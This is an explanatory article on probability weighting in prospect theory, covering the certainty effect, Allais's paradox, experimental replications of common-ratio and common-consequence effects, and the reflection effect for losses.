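# Probability weighting in prospect theory: small chances, near-certainties and gambling on losses

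## What do expected utility theory and prospect theory say?

Prospect theory is a psychological theory of how people choose between options when they know the possible outcomes and how likely each one is. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed it in *Prospect Theory* (1979) as an alternative to expected utility theory, which economists had long used both as a standard of rational choice and as a description of what people do. They challenged expected utility theory as a description, arguing that people depart from it in ways too systematic to be explained by carelessness. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) later revised prospect theory to handle gambles with many possible outcomes.

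Prospect theory differs from expected utility theory in two main ways. First, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, usually what they have now, and pay little attention to their total wealth. Second, a probability affects a choice through a "decision weight", which can be larger or smaller than the probability.

### Gambles and what they are worth

A prospect is a gamble described by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The notation (1,000, .50) means a 50% chance of 1,000 and otherwise nothing. Kahneman and Tversky's sample question offered a choice between this gamble and 450 for sure. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 a month. The respondents were students and university teachers. They answered anonymously, no money changed hands, and they were told there was no correct answer.

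The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, with each outcome multiplied by its probability. Here it is .50 × 1,000 + .50 × 0 = 500. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) noted in *Prospect Theory*, an early draft of the theory, that most people nevertheless take the sure 450. They are risk averse, meaning they would rather have a gamble's expected value for sure than play the gamble, and in this case they accept even less. Someone who turned down a sure 500 to toss the coin would be risk seeking.

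The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person finds as good as the gamble. For a 50% chance of 1,000, Kahneman and Tversky put it between 300 and 400 for most people. A certainty equivalent below the expected value indicates risk aversion, and one above it indicates risk seeking.

The same rule applies to losses. Suppose the coin costs you 1,000 if it lands tails and nothing if it lands heads, so the expected value is −500. If you would pay at most 400 to avoid the toss, your certainty equivalent is −400, which is higher than −500, so you are risk seeking. If you would pay up to 600, your certainty equivalent is −600 and you are risk averse.

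### Expected utility theory

Kahneman and Tversky attribute three tenets to expected utility theory as economists apply it.

They call one of them expectation. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the person wants it, and the utility of a gamble is the average of these numbers weighted by probability:

U(x₁, p₁; … ; xₙ, pₙ) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Another is asset integration, which means that people add every outcome to what they already own and judge the total. For someone with 5,000 pounds, the coin toss is an even chance of ending with 5,000 or 6,000. A person with wealth W accepts a gamble if the expected utility of W plus the gamble's outcomes is greater than u(W).

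The remaining tenet is risk aversion, which most economic applications add to the other two. It takes the form of a concave utility curve, which flattens as wealth grows because each extra pound adds less utility than the one before.

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed the concave curve long before the modern theory, in a 1738 Latin paper later translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). He observed that a thousand ducats matter more to a pauper than to a rich man. He supposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth.

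One of his examples shows how such a curve produces risk aversion. A man with 100 ducats bets 50 on a fair coin, so he ends with either 50 or 150.

- The utility of 50 is ln 50 = 3.91, and the utility of 150 is ln 150 = 5.01.
- The average of the two is 4.46.
- The sure fortune with a utility of 4.46 is just under 87 ducats.

The bet is fair in money, since it leaves him with 100 ducats on average, but taking it is as bad for him as losing 13 ducats. Losing 50 would lower his utility by 0.69, while winning 50 would raise it by only 0.41. Bernoulli then supposed that the gambler started with 200 ducats, in which case taking the same bet is only as bad as losing a little more than six.

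Under asset integration, utility depends on total wealth, which Bernoulli took to include even a beggar's ability to earn. Most gambles are small compared with total wealth, and any smooth utility curve is nearly straight over a short stretch, so it produces almost no risk aversion. Someone with 30,000 Israeli pounds and Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would value a coin toss for 1,000 pounds or nothing at about 496, very close to its expected value of 500. To value it at 400, the person would need a total wealth of only 800. A more sharply curved utility function would lower the 496, so the example does not refute expected utility theory. But Kahneman and Tversky report that the certainty equivalent, the sure amount people value as much as the gamble, stays between 300 and 400 over a wide range of wealth, as one would expect if people think about the 1,000 and hardly at all about the rest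 of what they own.

### The independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of rules, or axioms, must choose as though maximising expected utility. The most disputed axiom, independence, requires that if you prefer one gamble to another, you still prefer it after both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion.

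The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) describes a mixture as a lottery whose prizes are tickets to other lotteries. Suppose that Anna prefers 450 for sure to a 50% chance of 1,000. Now suppose that she receives the option she picks only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise receives nothing. Her options become a 50% chance of 450 and a 25% chance of 1,000. Under the independence axiom, she must still prefer the chance of 450.

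The algebra is short. Leave her existing wealth aside and set u(0) = 0. Anna's first preference means that

u(450) > .50 u(1,000).

Halving both sides gives

.50 u(450) > .25 u(1,000),

which is the preference for (450, .50). If tails paid 200 instead of nothing, both sides would gain the same term, .50 u(200), and the inequality would hold as before. None of these steps depends on the shape of the utility curve. So if people break the axiom, no amount of redrawing the curve will bring their choices back within the theory.

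Tversky and Kahneman's *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* gives an everyday example of the axiom. If you prefer A to B, you should also prefer winning A if it rains tomorrow to winning B if it rains tomorrow, because you get nothing either way if it stays dry. The usual defence is that only one state of the world will occur, so a choice should depend only on the states in which the options differ. Many theorists still reject the axiom, even as a rule for rational people. Tversky and Kahneman rank it last in normative appeal among the four main principles behind expected utility theory, well below the rule against picking an option that is worse in every respect. The axiom and its close relatives have several names, and the original account of prospect theory uses "substitution axiom".

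### Prospect theory

In prospect theory a choice has two phases. In the first, editing, people simplify the options: they code outcomes as gains or losses, and they often drop whatever the options have in common. In the second, evaluation, they attach a value to each edited gamble and choose the highest. For a gamble that pays x with probability p, y with probability q, and otherwise nothing, the value is

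V = w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y)

Here v(x) is the subjective value of gaining or losing x, and w(p) is the decision weight for the probability p. (Kahneman and Tversky wrote π where most later authors write w.) Gaining or losing nothing has a value of 0, an impossible outcome has a weight of 0, and a certain one has a weight of 1. The formula multiplies and adds as in expected utility theory, but it uses decision weights instead of probabilities and the value of a change instead of the utility of total wealth.

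The one exception is when every outcome is a gain or every outcome is a loss. People then set aside the amount they are sure to gain or lose. They treat a gamble with a 25% chance of 400 and a 75% chance of 100 as a sure 100 plus a 25% chance of 300 more, so its value is v(100) + w(.25)[v(400) − v(100)].

For the coin toss, the formula reduces to V = w(.50)v(1,000). If a person's certainty equivalent is 350, v may be a straight line and the weight of an even chance .35, or the weight may be .50 and v may bend so that 350 feels half as good as 1,000, or both v and the weight may play a part. A single choice cannot separate these explanations, so values and weights are harder to measure than the utilities of expected utility theory.

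**The value function.** Three features define the curve v.

Prospect theory starts from a reference point, the level from which people count gains and losses. Kahneman and Tversky compare this to touch, where the same object feels hot or cold depending on the temperature the hand has adapted to. The reference point is usually what a person has now, but expectations can shift it. An unexpected tax deduction from a pay cheque feels like a loss, even though the cheque is a gain.

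The curve also flattens as gains or losses grow, a property called diminishing sensitivity. The step from a gain of 100 to a gain of 200 feels bigger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200, and the same holds for losses. Kahneman and Tversky tested this for gains by offering 68 people either a 25% chance of 6,000, or a 25% chance of 4,000 together with a separate 25% chance of 2,000. Every prize has the same probability, so the same decision weight multiplies every value and the choice depends on v alone. Of the 68 people, 82% chose the split prizes, so for most of them the values of 4,000 and 2,000 added up to more than the value of 6,000.

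Finally, the curve is steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion. Most people dislike an even bet to win or lose the same amount. Here too the weights cancel, since winning and losing are equally likely, so losing x must hurt more than gaining x pleases. *Choices, Values, and Frames* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984) reports that most of a group of undergraduates refused to stake $10 on a coin toss unless they stood to win at least $30. Loss aversion is different from risk aversion, because a strongly loss-averse person can still prefer a gamble to its expected value when the gamble has no possible losses.

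The weighting function w(p) turns stated probabilities into decision weights. It usually lies above p for small chances and below p for moderate and large ones, so a 1-in-1,000 chance gets more than a thousandth of the weight of a certainty, and a 90% chance gets less than nine tenths of that weight.

### Overweighting and overestimation

The weighting function describes how much influence a probability has on a choice. A person who overweights a chance gives it too much influence, and can do this while knowing the probability exactly. This differs from overestimating a chance, which means holding a false belief about it. People often say that lottery buyers "overestimate" their chances, which may be true of some of them, but the weighting function does not describe that error.

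Kahneman and Tversky explain the difference between a probability and a decision weight with a fair coin that pays 1,000 or nothing. Any reasonable person believes that the probability of winning is .50, which one can check by asking or by seeing whether the person minds betting on tails instead of heads. Yet the decision weight inferred from the person's choices is likely to be less than .50. The weight measures how much the chance of winning adds to the appeal of the gamble. In their 1977 draft, they write that such weights reflect attitudes toward uncertainty "and not merely degrees of belief".

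Decision weights therefore need not add up as probabilities do. If an even chance has a weight of .35, then heads and tails together have a weight of .70, even though the person choosing believes that the coin will land on one or the other.

In the classic experiments on small chances, the question gives the probability, say .001. Kahneman and Tversky assume, without testing it, that respondents believe this number. If respondents believe it, they cannot be overestimating the probability, so any extra influence the small chance has on their choice must come from the weight they give it.

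Outside the laboratory, people usually have to estimate probabilities themselves. Kahneman and Tversky note that in many real situations, overestimating and overweighting may act together to increase the impact of rare events. In an invented example, a homeowner's true risk of a flood is .001 a year, but she believes it is .002 and gives it a weight of .01 when deciding about insurance. The flood then counts ten times as much as its real probability would justify. Her mistaken belief accounts for a factor of two, and overweighting for a factor of five. Good flood records could correct the belief and so reduce the decision weight, but it would probably still be more than .001.

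## Why does a sure thing count for more than a near-certainty?

The certainty effect is people's tendency to give extra weight to a sure outcome compared with a very likely one. It leads them to break the independence axiom, so no utility curve can account for their choices. Kahneman and Tversky began their critique of expected utility theory with this effect, using examples adapted from the French economist Maurice Allais.

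### Allais's paradox

In 1953 Allais asked his readers to imagine two choices. The first was between 100 million francs for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second was between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people say they would take the sure 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second.

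Allais's example was a thought experiment about enormous sums. Kahneman and Tversky put a version with moderate sums, in Israeli pounds, to 72 people:

- Problem 1 offered 2,400 for sure, or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The sure 2,400 attracted 82%.
- Problem 2 offered a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500. The chance of 2,500 attracted 83%.

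More than half of the respondents made both popular choices. To see why expected utility theory rules this out, set u(0) = 0. Taking the sure 2,400 in Problem 1 means that

u(2,400) > .33 u(2,500) + .66 u(2,400).

Subtracting .66 u(2,400) from both sides leaves

.34 u(2,400) > .33 u(2,500).

Taking the chance of 2,500 in Problem 2 means exactly the reverse, .33 u(2,500) > .34 u(2,400).

Problem 2 is Problem 1 with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options. Economists call the shared part a common consequence and the switch in preference the common-consequence effect. In both problems, the option with the larger prize has a one-percentage-point higher chance of winning nothing. That difference matters a great deal to people when the alternative is certain, but hardly at all when the chances of winning are 33% and 34%.

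### Scaling both chances down

Problems 3 and 4, also adapted from Allais, are simpler. Kahneman and Tversky put each to 95 people.

- Problem 3 offered 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. The sure 3,000 attracted 80%.
- Problem 4 offered a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. The chance of 4,000 attracted 65%.

Problem 4 is Problem 3 with both chances divided by four, so a switch between them is called the common-ratio effect. The popular choice in Problem 3 means that

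u(3,000) > .80 u(4,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) > .80.

The popular choice in Problem 4 means that

.20 u(4,000) > .25 u(3,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) < .80.

A person's utility curve fixes this ratio. A sharply bending curve might give a ratio of .90, so the person should take the 3,000 option both times. With an almost straight curve, the ratio might be .76, and they should take the 4,000 option both times. No curve gives a ratio both above and below .80. Including existing wealth does not change this, because setting u(0) = 0 only fixes where the utility scale starts.

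Many individual respondents were inconsistent, which isn't always the case when majority choices are inconsistent. If 80% chose one way and 65% the other, at least 45% must have done both, and Kahneman and Tversky report that more than half of their respondents violated expected utility theory.

The effect also appears with prizes other than money. Of 72 people, 78% preferred a sure one-week tour of England to a 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy. When the chances fell to 10% for the short tour and 5% for the long one, 67% preferred the long tour.

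Prospect theory accounts for all these choices through its decision weights. Cutting a chance from 100% to 25% reduces its weight by a larger proportion than cutting it from 80% to 20%. The same effect makes a sure loss especially unattractive.

### Certainty that depends on a condition

An outcome that only seems certain can have the same appeal. In Problem 10, Kahneman and Tversky described a two-stage game. In the first stage, a player has a 75% chance of leaving with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching the second. The second stage offers either 3,000 for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000, but the player must choose between them before the game starts.

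Picking the 3,000 gives a 25% chance of 3,000 overall. Picking the gamble gives a 20% chance (.25 × .80) of 4,000. These are the odds in Problem 4, where only 35% chose the 3,000. In the two-stage game, 78% of 141 people chose the 3,000, almost the same share as in Problem 3, where it really was certain.

Kahneman and Tversky argue that people drop the stage that both options share and compare what remains, 3,000 for sure against an 80% chance of 4,000. These players therefore satisfy the independence axiom, since they make the same choice with or without a lottery in front of it, but they break the rule that only the final odds should matter. The same odds can thus produce a certainty effect or not, depending on whether the description contains a sure thing.

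The economist Richard Zeckhauser suggested another example, in which the sure thing is survival. Suppose you must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver, but you can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people feel they would pay far more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although either removal lowers the risk of death by the same amount, one chance in six.

Expected utility theory implies the opposite. Assume money is worthless to a dead player, so death has a utility of 0, and let u(W) be the utility of surviving with wealth W.

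- With one bullet, the most you would pay, x, satisfies u(W − x) = (5/6) u(W).
- With four bullets, the most you would pay, y, satisfies (3/6) u(W − y) = (2/6) u(W), so u(W − y) = (2/3) u(W).

Since 2/3 is less than 5/6, y is larger than x. The player with four bullets should pay more, because that player will probably not live to spend the money. The example rests on intuition rather than data, and someone who cares about leaving money to their family could reasonably reject the assumption that money has no value after death.

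### Bets without stated odds

All the problems so far come with stated probabilities, and most of the respondents were students or university teachers. Tversky and Kahneman changed both in a test on 156 money managers at a workshop. The payoffs depended on how far the Dow Jones share index would rise by the next day's close, so the managers had to judge the odds themselves.

| | Rise under 30 points (or a fall) | Rise of 30 to 35 points | Rise over 35 points | Share choosing it |
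|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, safe bet | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| Choice 1, risky bet | $25,000 | 0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Choice 2, safer bet | 0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| Choice 2, riskier bet | 0 | 0 | $75,000 | 77% |

In each choice, both bets pay the same amount if the index rises by less than 30 points. That shared payment is $25,000 in the first choice and zero in the second, and the choices are otherwise identical. Under the independence axiom, a manager who takes the safe bet in the first choice should take the safer one in the second. But 53% of the managers took the safe bet in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. The percentages imply that only about 8% switched in the opposite direction.

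Tversky and Kahneman repeated the design with 98 Stanford students, who bet on the score in a football game against Berkeley. The prizes were $10 and $30, and a random tenth of the students were paid according to one of their choices. The certainty effect's predicted switch appeared in 46% of students, and the percentages imply that about 16% made the opposite switch. The effect therefore does not depend on stated probabilities or large imaginary sums, though it was weaker with these small, partly real prizes.

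### How often do experiments reproduce the effect?

Experimenters have since run many versions of Allais's problems, and the results vary more than textbook accounts suggest. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, collected 143 experimental designs with almost 15,000 pairs of choices. For each design, they compared how many people broke expected utility theory in the usual direction with how many broke it in the opposite direction. They found the usual effect in 85 designs, no effect in 43 and a reversed effect in 15.

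The common-consequence effect proved less reliable. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) gathered 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox a "fragile empirical finding". It appeared in 38 experiments, was absent in 27 and was reversed in 16.

The two reviews point to much the same conditions. Both effects are more likely when:

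- the prizes are large and imaginary;
- the middle prize is close to the top prize, as 2,400 is to 2,500;
- the experimenter states each option as a simple list of outcomes and chances, and not as a lottery over other lotteries.

The last condition is consistent with the two-stage game, in which people no longer switched their preference when a lottery came before the choice. The common-ratio effect is also more likely when the experimenter divides both chances by a large number.

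The size of the prizes can greatly affect how often people violate the theory. Blavatskyy and colleagues cite a 1989 experiment by the economist John Conlisk, in which 236 people faced Allais's problem with imaginary millions. About 44% violated the theory in the usual direction and 7% in the opposite one. In a small pilot with modest real prizes, Conlisk saw almost no violations. The economists Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller found a similar contrast in the Netherlands. When they offered low prizes in the laboratory, only 4 of 79 people violated the theory with imaginary money and 6 of 74 with real money. But real money does not always remove the effect. In a 1991 experiment by Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, with a real top prize worth about $26 in 2010 dollars, 36% of 160 people still violated the theory in the usual direction and 9% in the other.

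The common-consequence effect also depends on how the risky option differs from the safe one. In Allais's problem, moving from the sure 100 million to the gamble takes 11 percentage points of probability from the middle prize and gives ten to the top prize and one to winning nothing. When experimenters split the probability evenly between the top prize and nothing, the effect tends to reverse. One possible reason is that Allais's numbers make the second choice easy, because chances of 10% and 11% look almost the same and people choose the bigger prize. An even split removes that similarity.

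Experimenters have also often reused the same few numbers. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, re-sorted the experiments from both reviews and found that 34% of the common-ratio experiments used exactly the chances in Kahneman and Tversky's Problems 3 and 4, while 42% of the common-consequence experiments used Allais's. They then subtracted the share of people who broke the theory in the less usual direction from the share who broke it in the usual one. For the common-ratio effect, the difference was 30 percentage points at the classic numbers and 19 elsewhere. For the common-consequence effect, it was 17 and −3, a slight reversal.

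### How random errors can create or hide the effect

People sometimes pick the option they like less because they misread a question or do not bother to think about it. In pairs of choices, these errors do not necessarily cancel out, even over many people.

Suppose that Ben maximises expected utility but makes mistakes. On his utility scale 4,000 is worth 1 and 3,000 is worth .90.

- In Problem 3, the sure 3,000 is worth .90 to him and the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth .80. The gap is .10.
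- In Problem 4, the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth .225 and the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth .20. The gap is .025.

Ben prefers the 3,000 option both times, as the theory requires. But the gap in value between the options is only a quarter as large in Problem 4, so he is more likely to pick the wrong one there. Suppose he picks the wrong option 10% of the time in Problem 3. The logit model, a standard model of choice errors, then implies that he does so about 37% of the time in Problem 4. If his errors are independent, he takes the sure 3,000 in Problem 3 and the chance of 4,000 in Problem 4 in .90 × .37 = 33% of cases. He makes the opposite switch in .10 × .63 = 6% of cases. An experimenter who tested a hundred people like Ben would report a strong common-ratio effect, although none of them has any special liking for certainty.

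If the top prize is raised until it is worth 1.25 to Ben, an 80% chance of it is worth 1.00, against .90 for the sure 3,000. A 20% chance of it is worth .25, against .225 for a 25% chance of 3,000. The gaps are the same size as before, but he now prefers the risky option both times. With the same error rates, about 33% of cases show the reversed effect and 6% show the usual one. Such errors could hide a real certainty effect, so the result of an experiment can depend on which prize the experimenter chooses.

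McGranaghan and colleagues had worked out this problem for the common-ratio effect in a 2024 article, building on earlier work by others. Their remedy is to have people give valuations. The experimenter fixes the smaller prize and asks how large the bigger one must be to make the two options equally good. If people's errors average out to zero, the average answers are correct, and so are the differences between them. They found no systematic common-ratio preference in their experiments. The size and direction of the preference depended on the numbers, above all on how far the chances were scaled down.

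Other economists think the effects remain after the correction. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, in *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, applied a method that separates errors from preferences without assuming a particular theory of choice or form of error. In new experimental data, they found a systematic preference behind both effects that noise could not explain. A third possibility is that people mix imprecise calculation with simple shortcuts. *Noise and Bias* presents a model of this kind and two experiments, one on the certainty effect. Neither imprecision nor shortcuts alone explained the results.

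These findings conflict less than they seem to, because errors can distort an experiment on the certainty effect even if the effect is real. To learn how far the effect extends, experimenters need to measure it over a wide range of chances with a method that errors do not bias.

### Twenty combinations of chances

McGranaghan and colleagues tried to do this in 2022 with 2,102 online participants aged 18 to 31 in the United States and Western Europe. Each participant received $5, and one in five, chosen at random, also received a bonus that depended on one of their answers.

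The experiment linked the two effects in a single set of options. One example uses these:

- a sure $27;
- a gamble, which is a 90% chance of $35;
- a blend, which gives a 90% chance of the sure $27 and a 10% chance of playing the gamble. It works out as a 90% chance of $27, a 9% chance of $35 and a 1% chance of nothing.

To test for the common-ratio effect, people choose between the sure amount and the gamble, then choose again with both chances cut to a tenth of their original size. The test for the common-consequence effect replaces the gamble with the blend in the first choice and keeps the second choice the same. Comparing how much people like the gamble with how much they like the blend shows whether they like mixtures.

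The experimenters varied two numbers. One was the chance of winning the gamble, p, which was .3, .5, .8 or .9. The other was the scale factor, r, which ran from .1 to .8. In the example, p is .9 and r is .1. The scale factor is also the share of the gamble in the blend. For each combination, participants stated how large the top prize must be to make them indifferent. Call this prize H and the sure amount M. Expected utility theory requires the same H in all three comparisons:

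- sure amount against gamble: u(M) = p u(H);
- sure amount against blend: u(M) = pr u(H) + (1 − r) u(M), which simplifies to u(M) = p u(H);
- both chances scaled down: r u(M) = pr u(H), which again simplifies to u(M) = p u(H).

The sure amount was always $30 times p, so a person who cared only about expected value would answer $30 every time. A higher answer means the person needs a bigger prize to take the risk. The table gives the average answers for five of the twenty combinations McGranaghan and colleagues tested.

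| Chance of winning the gamble (p) | Scale factor (r) | Sure amount against gamble | Sure amount against blend | Both chances scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | .2 | $39.4 | $38.7 | $35.2 |
| .8 | .3 | $42.2 | $39.4 | $35.9 |
| .5 | .2 | $38.6 | $29.2 | $34.0 |
| .3 | .2 | $35.6 | $26.4 | $32.2 |
| .8 | .8 | $40.6 | $41.3 | $42.6 |

The first two rows are close to the classic numbers and show the classic effects. People demanded a bigger prize to give up a sure amount, whether for the gamble or for the blend, than when no option was certain.

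When the gamble had a 50% or 30% chance of winning, people still demanded the most to swap the sure amount for the gamble, so the common-ratio effect remained. But they demanded less to swap the sure amount for the blend than they did in the scaled-down choice, which reverses the common-consequence effect. With a scale factor of .8, as in the last row, the common-ratio effect disappeared.

The third row is the most surprising if you think certainty has a special attraction. The sure amount is $15, and the blend gives an 80% chance of $15, a 10% chance of the top prize and a 10% chance of nothing. On average, people found the two equally good when the top prize was $29.2, which gives the blend an expected value of .80 × 15 + .10 × 29.2 = $14.92. They were willing to give up a sure $15 for a gamble worth slightly less on average.

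Some researchers suspect that valuations have their own bias because people drift towards the middle of a list of prizes. McGranaghan and colleagues therefore also asked people to choose between two options. They used pilot data to pick prizes for which errors like Ben's would push about equally in both directions, and they found the same patterns.

People differed widely around these averages. Only 21% of the sets of answers showed both classic effects, and the share was 29% even when the questions used numbers close to the classic ones. The most common pattern, found in just 15% of sets, combined a common-ratio effect, a reversed common-consequence effect and a liking for blends. Participants valued some options twice, so the experimenters could estimate how much of the variation was noise. About half of the variation in the valuations reflected stable differences between people.

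### Upside potential

These results are a problem for theories that imply the certainty effect at all probabilities. With the usual parameter values, both versions of prospect theory imply the common-ratio and common-consequence effects at every combination of probabilities. So do several rival theories in which people dislike disappointment or judge losses relative to their expectations. None of the leading formulas that McGranaghan and colleagues examined can produce the most common pattern in their data, even with unusual parameter values. Even with a far more flexible weighting curve, both versions of prospect theory fit the data much worse than a new model they devised.

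In their model, people care about "upside potential". They first decide which outcomes count as winning, which in this experiment means any amount above zero. They then value a gamble as

U = expected utility + (chance of winning something) × (expected valuation of the winnings)

The expected valuation of the winnings is a second average, found by multiplying the value g(x) of each winning amount x by the probability of winning x and adding up the results.

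A simple example of the model uses a sure $15, a 50% chance of $38 and the blend of the two from the third row of the table. Setting u(x) = x and g(x) = .727x makes the sure amount and the gamble equally good.

- The sure $15 has a value of 15 + 1 × 10.9 = 25.9.
- The gamble has a value of 19 + .5 × 13.8 = 25.9.
- The blend has a value of 15.8 + .9 × 11.5 = 26.1.

The blend is better than either of its parts because it makes winning something much more likely than the gamble does and offers a little more to win than the sure amount.

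The common-ratio effect follows from the multiplication. Cutting all chances to a fifth divides the expected utility by 5 but divides the second part of the formula by 25, because the chance of winning enters that part twice. The 20% chance of $15 now has a value of 3.4 and the 10% chance of $38 a value of 4.1, so someone who was indifferent between the original options now prefers the gamble. A sure amount gets a high value in the model because no other option has a higher chance of winning something. Certainty has no extra value of its own, so a 99% chance is almost as good.

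With these straight lines, the example still shows the usual common-consequence effect. To capture the reversals, McGranaghan and colleagues allowed g to be curved and fitted it to their 60 average valuations. The best-fitting curve was S-shaped, rising slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. It accounted for about three quarters of the variation in those averages.

They devised the model after seeing the results and fitted it to the same data, so it needs a test on new choices. It also doesn't specify which outcomes count as winning when none is zero, or how people treat losses. The curve may not apply to other stakes. A $30 prize might add a lot of upside in this experiment but very little in a version with prizes ten times as large.

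## Why can expected utility theory not explain gambling on losses?

People who play safe when they stand to gain will often take a bad gamble to avoid a loss. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of losing 4,000 (Problem 3'). The gamble has the worse expected value, a loss of 3,200, but 92% chose it. When the same amounts were gains (Problem 3), 80% preferred the sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000.

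Kahneman and Tversky called the reversal the reflection effect, because changing the sign of every outcome reflects the options around zero. They reported four pairs of choices that differed only in the sign of the outcomes.

| Problems | Options | Majority choice for gains | Majority choice for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3' | 3,000 for sure, or an 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,000 for sure (80%) | 80% chance of 4,000 (92%) |
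| 4 and 4' | 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 (65%) | 25% chance of 3,000 (58%) |
| 7 and 7' | 90% chance of 3,000, or a 45% chance of 6,000 | 90% chance of 3,000 (86%) | 45% chance of 6,000 (92%) |
| 8 and 8' | 0.2% chance of 3,000, or a 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 0.1% chance of 6,000 (73%) | 0.2% chance of 3,000 (70%) |

The majority preference reverses in every row, but Problem 4' is weak evidence. Its 58% majority was not statistically significant. If 95 people chose by tossing coins, they would split at least that unevenly about one time in seven. The other seven majorities were significant at the 1% level.

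Reflection does not always mean gambling on losses. In Problem 8', both options lose 6 pounds on average, and most people chose the one with the smaller possible loss. Most did gamble in Problems 3' and 7', where a loss was likely.

### A dislike of variance

The certainty effect for gains could be explained if people like a high expected value and dislike uncertainty about the result. The usual measures of that uncertainty are the variance of the outcomes and its square root, the standard deviation.

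Suppose that David will give up 14 pounds of expected value to remove 100 pounds of standard deviation.

- In Problem 3, the gamble is worth 200 more than the sure 3,000 on average, but its standard deviation is 1,600. David would give up 224 to avoid that much, so he takes the sure amount.
- In Problem 4, the chance of 4,000 is worth 50 more than the chance of 3,000 on average, and its standard deviation is only 301 higher. David would give up just 42 to avoid that, so he takes the chance of 4,000.

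David therefore makes both popular choices for gains. But in Problem 3', the sure loss has the higher expected value and no variance, so he has to accept it, while only 8% of respondents did. Kahneman and Tversky conclude that certainty makes gains more desirable and losses more painful, and is not attractive in itself.

Their 1977 draft uses the same evidence against two other explanations of the certainty effect. If people disliked gambling, or feared regretting a gamble that went wrong, they should also prefer the sure loss. Saying that people dislike variance among gains and enjoy it among losses only restates the finding. It also treats gains and losses as different kinds of outcome, which expected utility theory does not do when applied to total wealth.

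### A concave utility of wealth

With the usual concave utility of wealth, expected utility theory forbids the popular choice in Problem 3', however rich or poor the person is. Let W be the person's wealth. On a concave curve, losing a gamble's average loss for sure is at least as good as playing the gamble:

u(W − 3,200) ≥ .80 u(W − 4,000) + .20 u(W).

Since more money is better than less, u(W − 3,000) is greater than u(W − 3,200). The sure loss of 3,000 must therefore have a higher expected utility than the gamble.

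Under Bernoulli's logarithmic utility curve, the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of about 3,245 for someone with 30,000 pounds. This person should pay up to that amount to avoid the gamble, yet 92% of respondents preferred it to a certain loss of 3,000.

A defender of the theory can reply that concavity is an extra assumption, since the axioms do not determine the shape of the utility curve.

### A curve with a convex stretch

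In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used this freedom to try to explain why people buy both insurance, which reduces risk, and lottery tickets, which add to it. As Kahneman and Tversky recount, Friedman and Savage proposed a utility of wealth that is concave in some regions and convex, or steepening, in others.

A utility curve that is convex just below a person's present wealth, W, can explain Problem 3'. If W − 4,000 has a utility of 0 and W has a utility of 1, the gamble has an expected utility of .80 × 0 + .20 × 1 = .20. On a straight curve, W − 3,000 would have a utility of .25, and the person would accept the sure loss. On a convex curve, W − 3,000 could have a utility of .15, and the person would prefer the gamble. Such a curve need not be strange, since a debtor whom bankruptcy protects from further losses has one.

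This reply can explain any single choice, but explaining the popular choices in both problems requires a coincidence. The curve would have to get steeper as wealth rises to its present level, to explain Problem 3', and flatten above that level, to explain Problem 3. The bend would therefore have to be close to the current wealth of most respondents, who included both students and university teachers. That is suspicious but not impossible, since each person may have a different curve.

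### The same final wealth, described in two ways

Kahneman and Tversky found a way to hold final wealth fixed while changing what counts as a gain or a loss. They gave two problems to different groups:

- Problem 11 told 70 people that they had received 1,000 in addition to whatever they owned. They then chose between a sure gain of 500 and a 50% chance of gaining 1,000. The sure gain attracted 84%.
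- Problem 12 told 68 people that they had received 2,000. They then chose between a sure loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000. The gamble attracted 69%.

In both problems, the safe option leaves a person with W + 1,500, and the gamble gives an even chance of ending with W + 1,000 or W + 2,000. A person who cares only about final wealth therefore compares u(W + 1,500) with .50 u(W + 1,000) + .50 u(W + 2,000) both times, and the result is the same whatever the shape of u. Yet 16% gambled in one group and 69% in the other, a difference far too large to come from chance differences between the groups.

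The result also counts against theories that replace probabilities with weights but still value outcomes by final wealth. Problems 11 and 12 offer the same final amounts with the same probabilities, so these theories predict the same choice in both, whatever weights they use.

The size of the bonus does not seem to explain the difference in choices. In their 1977 draft, Kahneman and Tversky describe a version with the bonuses of 1,000 and 2,000 swapped, and people chose as before. Changing the bonus alone by 1,000 had little or no effect, while moving 1,000 from the bonus into the gamble reversed the majority choice.

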